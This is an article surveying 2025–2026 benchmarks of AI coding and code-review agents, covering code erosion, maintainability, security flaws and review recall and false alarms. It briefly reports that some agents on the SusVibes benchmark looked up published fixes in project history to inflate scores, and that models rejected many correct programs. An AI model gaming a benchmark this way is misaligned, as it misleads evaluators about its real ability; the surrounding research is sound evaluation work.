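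Orlanski and colleagues also measured how far the complexity of a program gathers in a few large functions, which they call structural erosion. They give each function *f* a mass:

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

*CC* is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the function, and *SLOC* is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a *CC* above 10. For example, a 100-line function with 20 paths has a mass of 200. Ten 9-line functions, each with two paths, have a combined mass of 60. A program made up of these 11 functions has an erosion of 200/260, or 77%.

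Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' programs and 34% in 473 human-run Python projects. It rose during 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the human projects. The comparison is loose because the agents were building small new programs and repeatedly received large requirements, while many of the human projects were mature. Telling GPT-5.5 to avoid bloated code cut its erosion from 49% to 21%, but the share of rounds in which it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

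Agents also break things when they maintain existing projects. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 tasks of up to 20 rounds each. In every round, one agent studied the failing tests and wrote up to five requirements, and another changed the code to meet them. Most models broke at least one previously passing test in more than 75% of the tasks, though two Claude Opus models did so in fewer than half. A task counts against the model even if the agent repaired the damage a round later, so these figures overstate how often the final code was worse. SWE-EVO, a similar benchmark, uses real software upgrades, but *SWE-Chain* (2026) describes SWE-EVO's tasks as end-to-end, so SWE-EVO provides less evidence of how agents cope with their own earlier changes.

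### Whether agents' code is harder to build on

The decline over the rounds in SlopCodeBench may be due mostly to harder requirements in the later rounds rather than to the agents' code. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the two explanations. They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents made the second and third changes in each sequence twice, once on the developers' code and once on the code they had produced themselves in the earlier changes. The task, the model and the hidden tests were the same both times.

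In one sequence of tasks, an agent made a mistake in how a program splits its input into lines. It solved the next task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it reused the faulty logic and failed.

Across 1,996 such pairs, agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code than on the developers' code. When the tests from the earlier tasks also had to pass, the gap grew to 14 points (19.6% on their own code, 33.6% on the developers'). Most of this gap came from the 68% of pairs in which the agent's own code already failed an earlier test before the new task began. Agents working on that code ended with every test passing in only 1.9% of cases. When their own code passed all the earlier tests, agents did about as well on it as on the developers' code.

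This is fairly good news for companies with thorough tests, because they can block changes that fail those tests. The agents in the study didn't have this help because they never saw the hidden tests. The two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, also failed about half or more of the first tasks, and a more accurate model would leave less broken code.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring result. The researchers deleted the contents of some functions in existing projects, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. An agent then attempted a further task on either the agent-written version or the original human code. Agents did worse on the agent-written version in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points. The clearest predictors of failure were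 small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors.

That study used older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may explain part of the disagreement. Memorization may also explain part of it, because many of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and a memorized fix will fit the original code better than a rewritten version of that code. However, the reassuring result of Pan and colleagues rests on only 619 pairs. Passing the earlier tests probably removes most of the extra difficulty, but perhaps not all of it.

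In both studies, standard measures of complexity mostly failed to predict which later tasks would go wrong, so high erosion looks less alarming. But neither study followed the code for more than three changes, and agents did the later work in both. People may find a 240-line function much harder to work with than agents do.

### Working code that isn't secure

Functional tests check that a program does what its users want, but they rarely check what happens when someone tries to abuse it. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested function and security separately. It had 11 models write the server side of small web applications, ran functional tests, and then attacked the working programs with exploits written by security experts.

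One of the applications is a calculator that receives a sum as text and returns the result. In Python, the shortest way to write its central function is:

```python
def compute(expression):
    return eval(expression)
```

`compute("2 + 3")` returns 5, so the function passes an ordinary test. But it uses `eval`, which runs any Python code it receives. A visitor could send a command that deletes files, rather than a sum, and the server would run it. The function should accept only numbers and arithmetic signs, and it should limit the size of the calculation so that a visitor can't tie up the server.

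In February 2025, at least one exploit succeeded against about half of the working programs from each model. The best model produced a working, secure program in only 35% of cases. The true share of vulnerable programs can only be higher, because every successful exploit proves a vulnerability and the programs that withstood the exploits may still be vulnerable.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested agents on larger existing projects with a benchmark called SusVibes. Each of its 186 tasks asks for a feature that a human developer once wrote with a security flaw and that the project later repaired. The request doesn't mention the flaw. The security company Endor Labs has since run newer models on SusVibes tasks. The last column of this table follows from the two before it:

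| Model and harness | Tested by | Working | Working and secure | Vulnerable share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Kimi K2, SWE-agent | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | 21.5% | 5.4% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SWE-agent | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | 18.3% | 6.5% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SWE-agent | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | 37.1% | 12.9% | 65% |
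| GPT-5.5, Cursor | Endor Labs, April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | Endor Labs, September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

Some of these flaws are hard to see in a diff. In one task, the model had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a widely used web framework. If an account has no usable password, the secure version performs a dummy check so that the reply takes as long as usual. Claude Sonnet 4's version returned immediately. It gave the correct result and passed the functional tests, but an attacker could time the replies to find out which usernames exist.

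The percentages in the last column don't apply to ordinary code, because Zhao and colleagues chose features that a human developer had first implemented insecurely. Those first versions would score zero for security on this benchmark, so the results can't show that agents write less secure code than people do. They do show that a company can't treat passing functional tests as evidence of security in code that handles passwords, payments or input from strangers.

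Newer models are probably better at this, but the table shows only roughly how much better. The harnesses differ, and Endor Labs sells security products, so it benefits when AI-written code looks unsafe. Cheating, however, inflates the scores. Endor Labs found that some agents looked up the published fix in a project's history, and it later re-scored several models whose results had been too high.

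Warning the agent about security weaknesses helps only a little. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 which type of weakness to avoid in each task, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, and about 73% of the working solutions were still vulnerable. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, 14.5% of its solutions worked and were secure, but the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 57% to 50%.

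## Tests of review agents on bugs confirmed by humans

Tests miss many of the faults that coding agents leave in code, so a company that merges the agents' work needs reviewers to find them. CRBugBench, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, is the most detailed measurement of how well review agents do this. It consists of 1,800 pull requests, each containing a bug that a person found and developers then fixed. The review agent gets the pull request as it stood before the fix and has to find the bug.

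Earlier benchmarks mostly compared an agent's comments with those of the original human reviewers. Yang and colleagues object that many human comments are trivial and that human reviewers also miss problems, so an agent could be penalized for reporting a real bug that nobody had mentioned. Bugs that developers chose to fix are a more reliable standard.

### From the fix back to the pull request

The public part of CRBugBench has 1,000 tasks from 98 popular open-source projects in five programming languages. In half of the tasks, a human reviewer caught the bug before the pull request was merged. In the other half, the bug was found only after the merge.

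The bugs caught before merge come from review discussions. The researchers sampled 90 discussions per project, spread evenly over the project's history, and had a language model discard those that weren't about bugs, such as discussions of style or naming. This left 865 of the 8,639 discussions. The agent receives the version of the code that the human reviewer commented on.

Bugs found after merge take more work, because the fix shows where the bug was but not which pull request introduced it. The researchers used SZZ, an algorithm from 2005 named after its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. For the online shop's discount bug, it would work like this:

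1. List the lines that the fix removed or altered. Here there is only one, `total > 100`.
2. Look up in git which earlier commit (a recorded set of changes) last touched that line.
3. Find the pull request that the commit belonged to. If the fix altered several lines, pick the pull request that accounts for most of them.

That pull request becomes the review task, and a good reviewer should notice that its condition excludes an order of exactly 100 euros.

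SZZ makes many mistakes. If a developer had re-indented the line a month before the fix, SZZ would blame that harmless change. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) tested the original algorithm on five datasets for which the true origin of each bug is known. On average, 41% to 54% of the commits it blamed had introduced the bug.

Yang and colleagues therefore kept only the 12 clearest cases per project and had Claude Opus 4.8 check whether the blamed lines had introduced the bug. This check eliminated 432 of 1,168 cases. The researchers also examined 40 bugs from the finished collection by hand and judged 37 of them to be real defects that a reviewer could have detected. Because the sample was small, the share of unsound tasks in the collection could be anywhere from about 3% to 20%, so even a perfect reviewer would probably score below 100%.

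SZZ also cannot trace a bug when the fix only adds lines, such as a missing check on a user's input, because there is no old line to follow. If the shop's team later repaired the refund code, SZZ would trace the changed line to the pull request that first wrote it, not to the discount fix that left it out of date. The after-merge half of CRBugBench will therefore contain few bugs caused by a pull request's failure to change something elsewhere, which are probably harder than most for reviewers to catch.

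### The review and the judges

The agent works in a copy of the codebase from which the researchers have deleted all later history. They give it the title and description of the pull request but don't tell it that the change contains a bug. It writes a list of findings, ranked by severity.

A panel of three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash) then compares each finding with the known bug, and the majority decides whether they match. The judges come from three companies, so a judge biased towards reviews by its own company's models cannot decide the outcome alone. The researchers judged 40 samples themselves, and their agreement with the panel was 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

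The main score is recall within the agent's five highest-ranked findings. It represents a developer who reads five comments and ignores the rest.

### Recall before and after merge

These are the results for six of the ten models on public code. All ran in Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, at high effort settings where available. The cost is the average over both kinds of task.

| Model | Caught before merge | Found after merge | Cost per review |
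|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | $0.24 |

Every model did worse on the bugs found after merge, which is unsurprising because those bugs had already got past the project's human reviewers and tests. The first column is more relevant to a company that wants to replace its human reviewers, and it shows that Claude Opus 5 missed about one in five of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. For a company that wants to add an agent to its human reviewers, the second column is more relevant. Claude Opus 5 found almost two thirds of the bugs that people had let through, so on this benchmark people and the agent together would catch about 82% of the bugs.

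Averaged over both halves, recall rose from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, the best result for a February 2026 model, to 71.9% for Claude Opus 5 in July. Part of this increase comes from longer reviews, since Claude Opus 4.6 posted just over two findings per review and Claude Opus 5 posted more than six. If only the top-ranked finding counts, the increase is much smaller, from about 36% to 42%. A developer who reads five findings gets the full benefit but also has more findings to check, some of which may be false alarms.

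The 71.9% also depends on the researchers' choice to use equal numbers of the two kinds of bug. For a project whose bugs are mostly found after merge, the figure should be closer to 64%.

A review by Claude Opus 5 took 9.8 minutes on average and cost $2.97. At 71.9% recall, that comes to about $4.13 for each known bug it found. In ordinary work, most pull requests probably don't contain a serious bug. If one in ten does, the cost per bug found rises to about $41, not counting the time developers spend reading the other findings. GPT-5.6 Luna had 78% of Claude Opus 5's recall at 21% of the cost.

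### Two private codebases

The other 800 tasks come from two private codebases for online collaboration and productivity products at one large company. The company is presumably Microsoft, because Yang and colleagues all did this work there and call the codebases "our internal repositories". The private codebases average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the public projects.

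The researchers ran four of the strongest models on these tasks, and recall dropped by up to 25.5%. They don't say whether this means percentage points or a share of the original recall, but it is probably points, because elsewhere in the paper they write gains in points as percentages. If so, the model with the largest drop found somewhere between about 30% and 46% of the private bugs, since the four models had found between 56% and 72% of the public ones.

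One reason is that only 22.8% of the bugs in the private tasks were visible in the diff itself, compared with 46.1% in the public tasks. But this difference explains only a fifth of the drop. Codebase size alone is probably not the main cause either, since it had no significant effect among the public projects, though these were far smaller on average.

Training data may explain a good part of the rest. The public tasks date from 2015 to 2026, so the models had probably seen many of these projects during training, and perhaps also the bug reports and fixes. The researchers deleted the later history from each task, but this does not remove what a model had already learned. They are confident that the private code was not in any model's training data. The private results are therefore a better guide for a company with private code, even though they come from a single company and nobody outside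 it can check them.

The researchers work at Microsoft, which also owns GitHub, the company that sells Copilot, so they had an interest in the results. Their finding that Copilot CLI did better as a harness than Anthropic's Claude Code deserves some caution. Their main results don't look promotional, though. The best models were Anthropic's, recall was much worse on Microsoft's own code, and the researchers recommend that people keep the final decision on consequential changes.

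### What makes a bug hard to find

Yang and colleagues used logistic regression to work out which bugs the agents tended to miss. This method estimates how each feature of a bug or pull request changes the odds of detection when the other features stay the same. The odds are the chance of finding the bug divided by the chance of missing it, so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5. A diff that is one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale) multiplies the odds by 0.591, which gives

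$$1.5 \times 0.591 \approx 0.89 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.89}{1 + 0.89} \approx 47\%$$

The last column of this table applies the same calculation to the other features:

| Feature | Odds ratio | A 60% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Bug is visible in the diff | 2.621 | 80% |
| Bug is severe | 1.906 | 74% |
| Diff mixes more kinds of change | 0.795 | 54% |
| Diff is one standard deviation larger | 0.591 | 47% |
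| Pull request fixes a bug instead of adding a feature | 0.521 | 44% |
| Bug affects usability instead of function | 0.454 | 41% |

Agents are less likely to find a bug when the pull request is itself a bug fix. The researchers suspect that the agent concentrates on whether the fix works and looks less at what else it might break. The shop's discount change is a bug fix, and its remaining fault lies outside the diff. If an agent has an 80% chance of finding a visible bug in a new feature, its chance falls to about 44% when both of these conditions apply. That figure is for an average bug of this kind, and the refund bug may be harder to find because the diff doesn't touch the faulty file.

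These are correlations, and a language model assigned many of the labels. Its labels agreed less well with the researchers' own for severity (0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1) and visibility (0.68) than for type of change (0.88). The programming language made no significant difference, but the benchmark includes only popular languages.

In the same study, human reviewers were better than the agents at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, and worse at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. The result for severe bugs may come partly from how the benchmark was built. A bug counts as a human miss only if someone later reported it, and people are more likely to report severe bugs. The data therefore omits many minor bugs that human reviewers missed, which makes the reviewers look worse at finding severe bugs than they are.

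### The right file and the wrong fault

Across the six largest models, the agent opened the file with the known bug in 95.6% of reviews, reported some fault in that file in 80.2%, and reported the known bug in 56.2%. Claude Opus 5 reported a fault in the right file in 91.9% of reviews and the known bug in 75%.

Yang and colleagues' conclusion that agents fail at diagnosis and not at finding the relevant code is somewhat too strong. The known bug is almost always in a file that the pull request changed, so the agent can find that file from the diff. But the agent often also needs a fact from somewhere else, such as how another part of the program uses the function, and the 95.6% doesn't show whether it opened the file containing that fact. Some of the 24 reviews may also have reported a real bug that nobody had noticed.

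In some failures, the agent accepted what the author had written about the code. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the pull request description both described what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did not work that way, but every model approved it.

The same thing could happen in the online shop with code like this:

```python
# 10% off orders of 100 euros or more
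if total > 100:
    total = total * 0.9
```

The comment states the shop's policy correctly, but the code doesn't follow it. A reviewer who assumes the code does what the comment says will miss the fault, but running the code once with a 100-euro order would reveal it. In another task, from the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 took the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

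Claude Opus 5 did better when it tested what the code did. In a task from the video downloader yt-dlp, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the program on them and found that the program could identify the livestream on only two of nine pages tested. In a task from GitExtensions, a graphical interface for git, it installed development tools and built a small project to prove that a library was missing from the finished program. But even this model ran code in only 9.7% of its turns.

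These cases come from a close reading of 20 tasks on which the agents' results differed, so they show how reviews fail but not how often each kind of failure occurs. Misplaced trust in descriptions could be a bigger problem when agents write the code. A coding agent usually writes the comments and the description too, and if it has misunderstood its own code, it will probably describe it wrongly. Someone could also write a misleading description on purpose to get harmful code past a review agent.

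### Effort, prompts and sub-agents

A company can try to raise recall without waiting for a better model. Yang and colleagues tested three main ways of doing so: a higher effort setting, which lets the model reason for longer; a prompt that asks for a comprehensive list of findings instead of only the important ones; and sub-agents, which a main agent sends to examine different parts of the problem. Recall in this table is again within the top five findings and averaged over both kinds of public task:

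| Change | Model | Recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort from low to maximum | GPT-5.6 Luna | 36% → 57% | 23 times as much |
| Comprehensive prompt | Claude Opus 4.8 | 58% → 64% | $1.76 → $1.94 |
| Comprehensive prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% → 63% | $1.77 → $1.59 |
| Comprehensive prompt | Claude Opus 5 | 72% → 71% | $2.97 → $3.18 |
| Sub-agents | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% → 58% | $1.77 → $6.44 |

More effort gave the largest gain but cost 23 times as much. Even at a high setting, Luna costs less than the larger models.

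The comprehensive prompt helped the two older models in the table most. The default prompt tells the agent to report only important findings, so the agent probably omits some real bugs that it detected with low confidence. With the comprehensive prompt, it lists these too, and some appear among the first five findings because the agent ranks severe bugs near the top. Claude Opus 5 found no more bugs in its top five with this prompt, perhaps because it already reported more than six findings per review by default. The comprehensive prompt raised that to about ten, which gives developers more to read.

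With sub-agents, GPT-5.6 Sol's recall fell by 3.7 points on the half of the benchmark made up of bugs caught before merge and rose by 6 points on the half made up of bugs found after merge. Each half has only 500 tasks, which gives each recall figure a margin of error of about four points, so small differences between setups are weak evidence that one is better. Pooling five separate reviews from the same model worked better than sub-agents, with a gain of 4.7 points, but cost about five and a half times as much as a single review.

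A harness can also start sub-agents by itself. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 used an average of nine sub-agents per review and the cost rose sharply, but in Copilot CLI it used none. A company that switches to a new model should therefore check cost as well as recall.

The gains from more effort can level off. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three newer models decide whether to accept or reject patches. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort, 47% at medium and 45% at high. Almost all of the improvement came from the step from low to medium, which roughly doubled the cost per review from 4 to 9 cents. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, most of the improvement came from the step from medium to high, so the best setting for one model may not be the best for another.

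### Findings that match no known bug

CRBugBench does not measure precision. Claude Opus 5 posted about 6.3 findings per review, and the known bug was among the first ten in about 77% of tasks. Its precision could be anywhere from about 12%, if all its other findings were false alarms, to 100%, if they were all real bugs that nobody had reported.

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives the best hint of how many of the bugs reported by AI models are real. It had ten models search the whole codebase of 20 projects for bugs, and compared their findings with the 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. No model found more than 21% of those bugs, and at most 8.1% of any model's findings matched one. But a panel of four of the ten models tried to reproduce a sample of the unmatched findings and confirmed 84% as real bugs. The researchers graded some of the findings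 themselves and mostly agreed with the panel.

So a finding that matches no known bug may still be a real bug. The 84% figure doesn't apply to CRBugBench, though, because searching a whole codebase is a different task from reviewing one change. A real bug may also not be worth a developer's time. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the real bugs the agents reported would still be unfixed after ten years.

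Recall has a similar problem, because CRBugBench contains only bugs that someone found. Undiscovered bugs are probably harder to find on average, so true recall is probably lower than 71.9%. But agents find different kinds of bugs from the ones maintainers fix. In PROBE, agents reported more faulty arithmetic and comparisons, while maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some kind of input. Agents may therefore do better on some undiscovered bugs than on known ones. Recall also depends a good deal on which known bugs a benchmark includes. On *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), another benchmark of review agents, the strongest agent detected only about a third of its bugs.

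### Who wrote the reviewed code

A company that lets agents write most of its code needs to know how well review agents find other agents' mistakes. CRBugBench provides little evidence on this, because people wrote most of the code in it.

Yang and colleagues don't report how much of the code came from agents, but the dates set a rough limit. The public tasks go back to 2015, and the researchers sampled the bugs caught before merge evenly over each project's history. The bugs found after merge probably come from fairly old pull requests, since someone had to discover and fix them first. Coding agents appeared only in 2024, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026), and spread on GitHub mainly between March and October 2025. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that still only 1.6% of commits in the projects it covers were attributed to AI in December 2025, and 6.7% in March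 2026.

If a fifth of the public tasks date from 2025 or later, and agents wrote 6.7% of the code in those, then agents wrote about 1.3% of the code in all the public tasks. The share could be several times higher, because many developers use agents without leaving a trace in the project's history, but it would still be small. It may be different in the private codebases.

The results might not carry over to code written by coding agents. Review agents do worse on larger diffs, and Goel and colleagues found that coding agents tend to change more lines than developers do for the same task. Coding agents may also make different kinds of mistakes, some of which could be easier to find.

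Shen and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 90 patches that agents had written for Django, the web framework, all of which had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Stricter tests and the researchers' own corrections identified 55 of the patches as wrong. Each of the three reviewer models accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at each of three effort settings. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches at each setting, so it accepted far more wrong patches than it rejected correct ones.

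Some of those acceptances may have been right, because for 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, the original issue may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. Two of the three researchers also work for Trust My Bot, which makes a harness that reviews code with AI before developers can share it.

Memory also affected these reviews. Given only the text of the issues, Claude Opus 5.5 could reproduce 67% of the changed lines in the official fixes, not counting lines that already appeared in the issue. But when its reasoning relied on a remembered fix, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise. The same model decided which reviews had relied on memory, and the patches in those reviews may have been harder to judge. They may also have looked convincing because they resembled the fixes that the model remembered.

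## False alarms, and why review benchmarks disagree

Suppose 10 out of 100 code changes are defective, and a review agent flags 70% of the defective changes and 20% of the sound ones. It flags 7 defective changes and 18 sound ones, so only 7 of its 25 warnings are correct. Its precision is 28%, even though it catches most of the defective changes and passes most of the sound ones.

The agent in this example gives one verdict per change, so there is a natural count of sound changes, which is missing when a reviewer posts separate findings. Its precision is

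$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,d}{r\,d + f\,(1-d)}$$

where *d* is the share of changes that are defective, *r* the share of defective changes that the agent flags and *f* the share of sound changes that it flags. If only 2% of the changes are defective, precision falls to 6.7%, or 14 false alarms for every defect caught. For half of its warnings to be correct, the agent would have to flag no more than 1.4% of the sound changes.

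Better coding agents therefore make a review agent's warnings less reliable, because they leave fewer defects to find. They also make the changes that the review agent passes safer. In the first example, 3 of the 75 passed changes are defective (4%), compared with about 0.8% in the second. A company could ask people to read only the flagged changes. In the first example, this would cut their reading by three quarters, but the company would merge 3 of the 10 defects without human review.

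In many benchmarks, half the examples are defective. On such a benchmark, the same agent's precision would be 78%, which is a poor guide to how many false alarms it would raise in ordinary work.

### Models that reject correct code

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) measured how often models reject correct code, which it calls over-correction. The study used more than 700 short programming tasks, each with one correct and one buggy program. Five models read a task and one of its programs, then judged whether the program met the requirement. The models could not run the code. With the shortest prompt, they had to answer only yes or no. With a longer one, they also had to explain the answer, and with the longest, they also had to propose a fix if the answer was no.

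With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct programs in MBPP, the largest of the three task collections. That rose to 74.1% when it had to explain its answer and to 87.9% when it also had to propose a fix. Meanwhile, the share of buggy programs it accepted fell from 3.7% to almost zero. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o caught about 19 more buggy programs than with the shortest and rejected 267 more correct ones, or 14 for each extra buggy program it caught. If one program in ten had been buggy instead of one in two, that figure would have been about 126.

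The prompt had a smaller or less consistent effect on the other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5% of the correct MBPP programs with the shortest prompt and 62.3% with the longest. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate rose from 34.7% to 39.6%, but it also accepted more buggy programs than GPT-4o did. Mistral Small's rate fell from 60.9% to 47.8% when it had to explain its answer, but rose to 74.3% when it also had to write a fix.

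Of the model's explanations for wrong rejections, 48.2% were claims that the program's logic was faulty, often with no example of an input on which it would fail. Another 14.1% relied on an invented requirement, and 13.2% were objections to a correct boundary. In the online shop, a reviewer might reject `total >= 100` in favor of `total > 100`, or reject the discount fix because it doesn't handle negative totals, which nobody had asked for. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

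Running the code removes many of these errors. Jin and Chen added a filter that ran both the original program and the model's proposed fix through tests, and overturned the rejection if the original passed. Averaged over the five models, wrong rejections with the longest prompt fell from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, while wrong acceptances rose slightly. However, the filter used the benchmark's own tests, which the correct programs pass by design, so a company with less thorough tests would see a smaller benefit.

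These error rates probably overstate the problem for current review agents. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and some task descriptions are ambiguous, so some rejections may have been reasonable. Newer models can err in the opposite direction, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the study by Shen and colleagues.

Changing the prompt can also reduce false alarms. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) tested audits of backtests, programs that simulate how a trading strategy would have done in the past. With an open-ended prompt, the audits caught 35 of 48 flawed programs but raised false alarms on 45 of 48 sound ones. With a narrower prompt, a DeepSeek model caught every flawed program and raised false alarms on 20.8% of the sound ones. When the prompt also allowed that the code might be clean, the model raised no false alarms and still caught every flawed program.

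Casting the model as a sceptic led to more false alarms. In a comparison of four roles, the "risk manager" and the "skeptical reviewer" produced 11 of the 12 false alarms. The models' own confidence was a poor filter. Even in audits with confidence above 0.85, 35% of the verdicts on sound programs were false alarms.

False alarms can do more harm when a coding agent acts on them, since it may change correct code. *CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2027) therefore introduces a checker that tests each finding against repaired versions of the code. A correct finding about a missing check should stop applying once someone adds the check, but should still apply after an unrelated edit. The checker told defective code from its repaired counterpart in 77% of matched pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It would do worse as a filter on ordinary changes, for the same reason as the reviewer in the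 first example: half of the code in the matched pairs is defective, and defects are rarer in ordinary changes.

### Useful comments that miss the bug

*CR-Bench-v2*, published in November 2026 by researchers at the software company Nutanix, measures detection and usefulness separately. In each of its 174 verified tasks, which come from SWE-bench Verified, the reviewer has to find a known bug in the pull request that supposedly introduced it. Three model judges label every comment as a hit on the known bug, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise. The detection rate is the share of bugs with at least one hit, and the usefulness rate is the share of comments that are not noise.

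The researchers tested four models in two harnesses. In one, the model read the diff once and wrote a review. In the other, it then criticised and revised its own review. They also tested Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial review agent. The best systems, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2, both with self-criticism, found 33.7% and 33.0% of the known defects, and 48.8% and 45.8% of the most severe ones.

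Gemini Code Assist had a usefulness rate of 78.0% but found only 8.1% of the known defects. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of its comments and the second is a share of the known defects. Suppose ten pull requests each contain one known bug, and a reviewer posts one comment on each. If eight comments are valid but only one is about the known bug, 80% of the comments are useful and the reviewer has found 10% of the bugs. A team that judged the reviewer by its comments would be satisfied and could not tell that it had missed the other nine bugs.

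Telling an agent to report everything is not a good remedy. The first version of the benchmark, *CR-Bench*, found that agents designed to identify every hidden issue could report so many false ones that the real ones were hard to find. In a test by Li and colleagues, Claude Code reached its highest recall, 28.9%, by posting 4,580 comments on 200 pull requests, with 7.23% precision. Their own tool had 33.9% precision at 20.0% recall.

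Measured precision can also be low because real bugs are missing from the answer key. PROBE's answer key covers 18 months of fixes. To estimate the size of this effect, Paina and colleagues projected how many bugs the maintainers would fix within five to ten years. An agent that found exactly those bugs would have a measured precision of 26% to 47%, because the maintainers had not yet fixed most of them.

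### Human comments as the answer key

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses human reviewers' comments as its standard but turns them into tests. The benchmark, c-CRAB, has 184 pull requests and 234 tests. Each test fails on the code that the reviewer criticised and passes on the version that resolved the criticism. The review agent comments on the original code, a coding agent revises the code according to those comments, and the test runs on the revised code. If the test passes, the review agent gets credit for the issue.

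In one case, a reviewer noticed that a function in a library for Telegram bots would crash on the input `[1]` instead of rejecting it. The test calls the function with `[1]` and checks that it returns `False`. OpenAI's Codex described the same fault in quite different words, and its comment led the coding agent to a fix that passed the test.

The four review agents passed between 20.1% (Codex) and 32.1% (Claude Code) of the tests. Zhang and colleagues' headline figure of about 40% is the share of tests that at least one of the four passed (41.5%). Human reviewers necessarily scored 100%, because the researchers kept only human comments that had led their coding agent to a passing fix.

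Only 18% of the tests run the code and check what it does. The rest inspect the source text for a particular change, so a reviewer can find a bug and still fail the test. In a pull request from the analytics company PostHog, a human reviewer wanted a text field without a length limit. Claude Code pointed out that the 200-character limit could cause failures and suggested 400, the limit on a similar field. It got no credit because the test checks for a field with no limit.

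The missed issues also often concerned documentation or design, which depend on a project's habits. Two annotators examined 92 of the agents' comments on six pull requests and judged 84% useful, so a low score on c-CRAB mostly means that the agents and human reviewers comment on different issues, not that the agents' reviews are worthless. A low score still matters to a company that wants to drop human review, because nobody would then raise the issues the agents miss.

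*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also used human reviews as the standard, for 1,000 pull requests from the 12 projects in SWE-bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each review discussion three times and listed the changes reviewers had requested. Zeng and colleagues kept a pull request only if the three lists agreed. They included pull requests with empty lists, so the benchmark can measure how often an AI reviewer raises false alarms on clean code.

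They concluded that the tools and models of 2025 did not perform well enough, and that the tools were better at finding functional errors than problems such as outdated documentation. Having a model merge several reviews and discard the weak points raised the F1 score by up to 43.67%, presumably relative to the original score. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

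It is high only if both are high. A reviewer with 90% recall and 10% precision has an F1 of 18%.

### Why one benchmark gives 72% and another 33%

The best agent in Yang and colleagues' CRBugBench found 71.9% of the known bugs, more than twice the share in the other two benchmarks with comparable figures:

| | CRBugBench | CR-Bench-v2 | c-CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single result | 71.9% | 33.7% | 32.1% |
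| Reviewer | Claude Opus 5 in Copilot CLI | GPT-5 mini with self-criticism | Claude Code |
| Code available | Whole codebase | Diff only | Whole codebase |
| Standard | Bugs that developers fixed | Bugs that developers fixed | Comments by human reviewers |
| Who decides | Majority of three models | Average of three models | Tests, after an agent has revised the code |

The age of the models probably explains much of the 38-point gap between CRBugBench and CR-Bench-v2. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 date from 2025. On CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, scored 24 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a difference equal to more than half the gap.

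Seeing only the diff must also have made CR-Bench-v2's reviewers miss some bugs. In CRBugBench's public tasks, fewer than half of the bugs were visible in the diff. The researchers at Nutanix describe a filter that removed bugs which need outside context, but the filtering model was given only the bug report and the later fix, so it couldn't check whether the bug was visible in the pull request under review.

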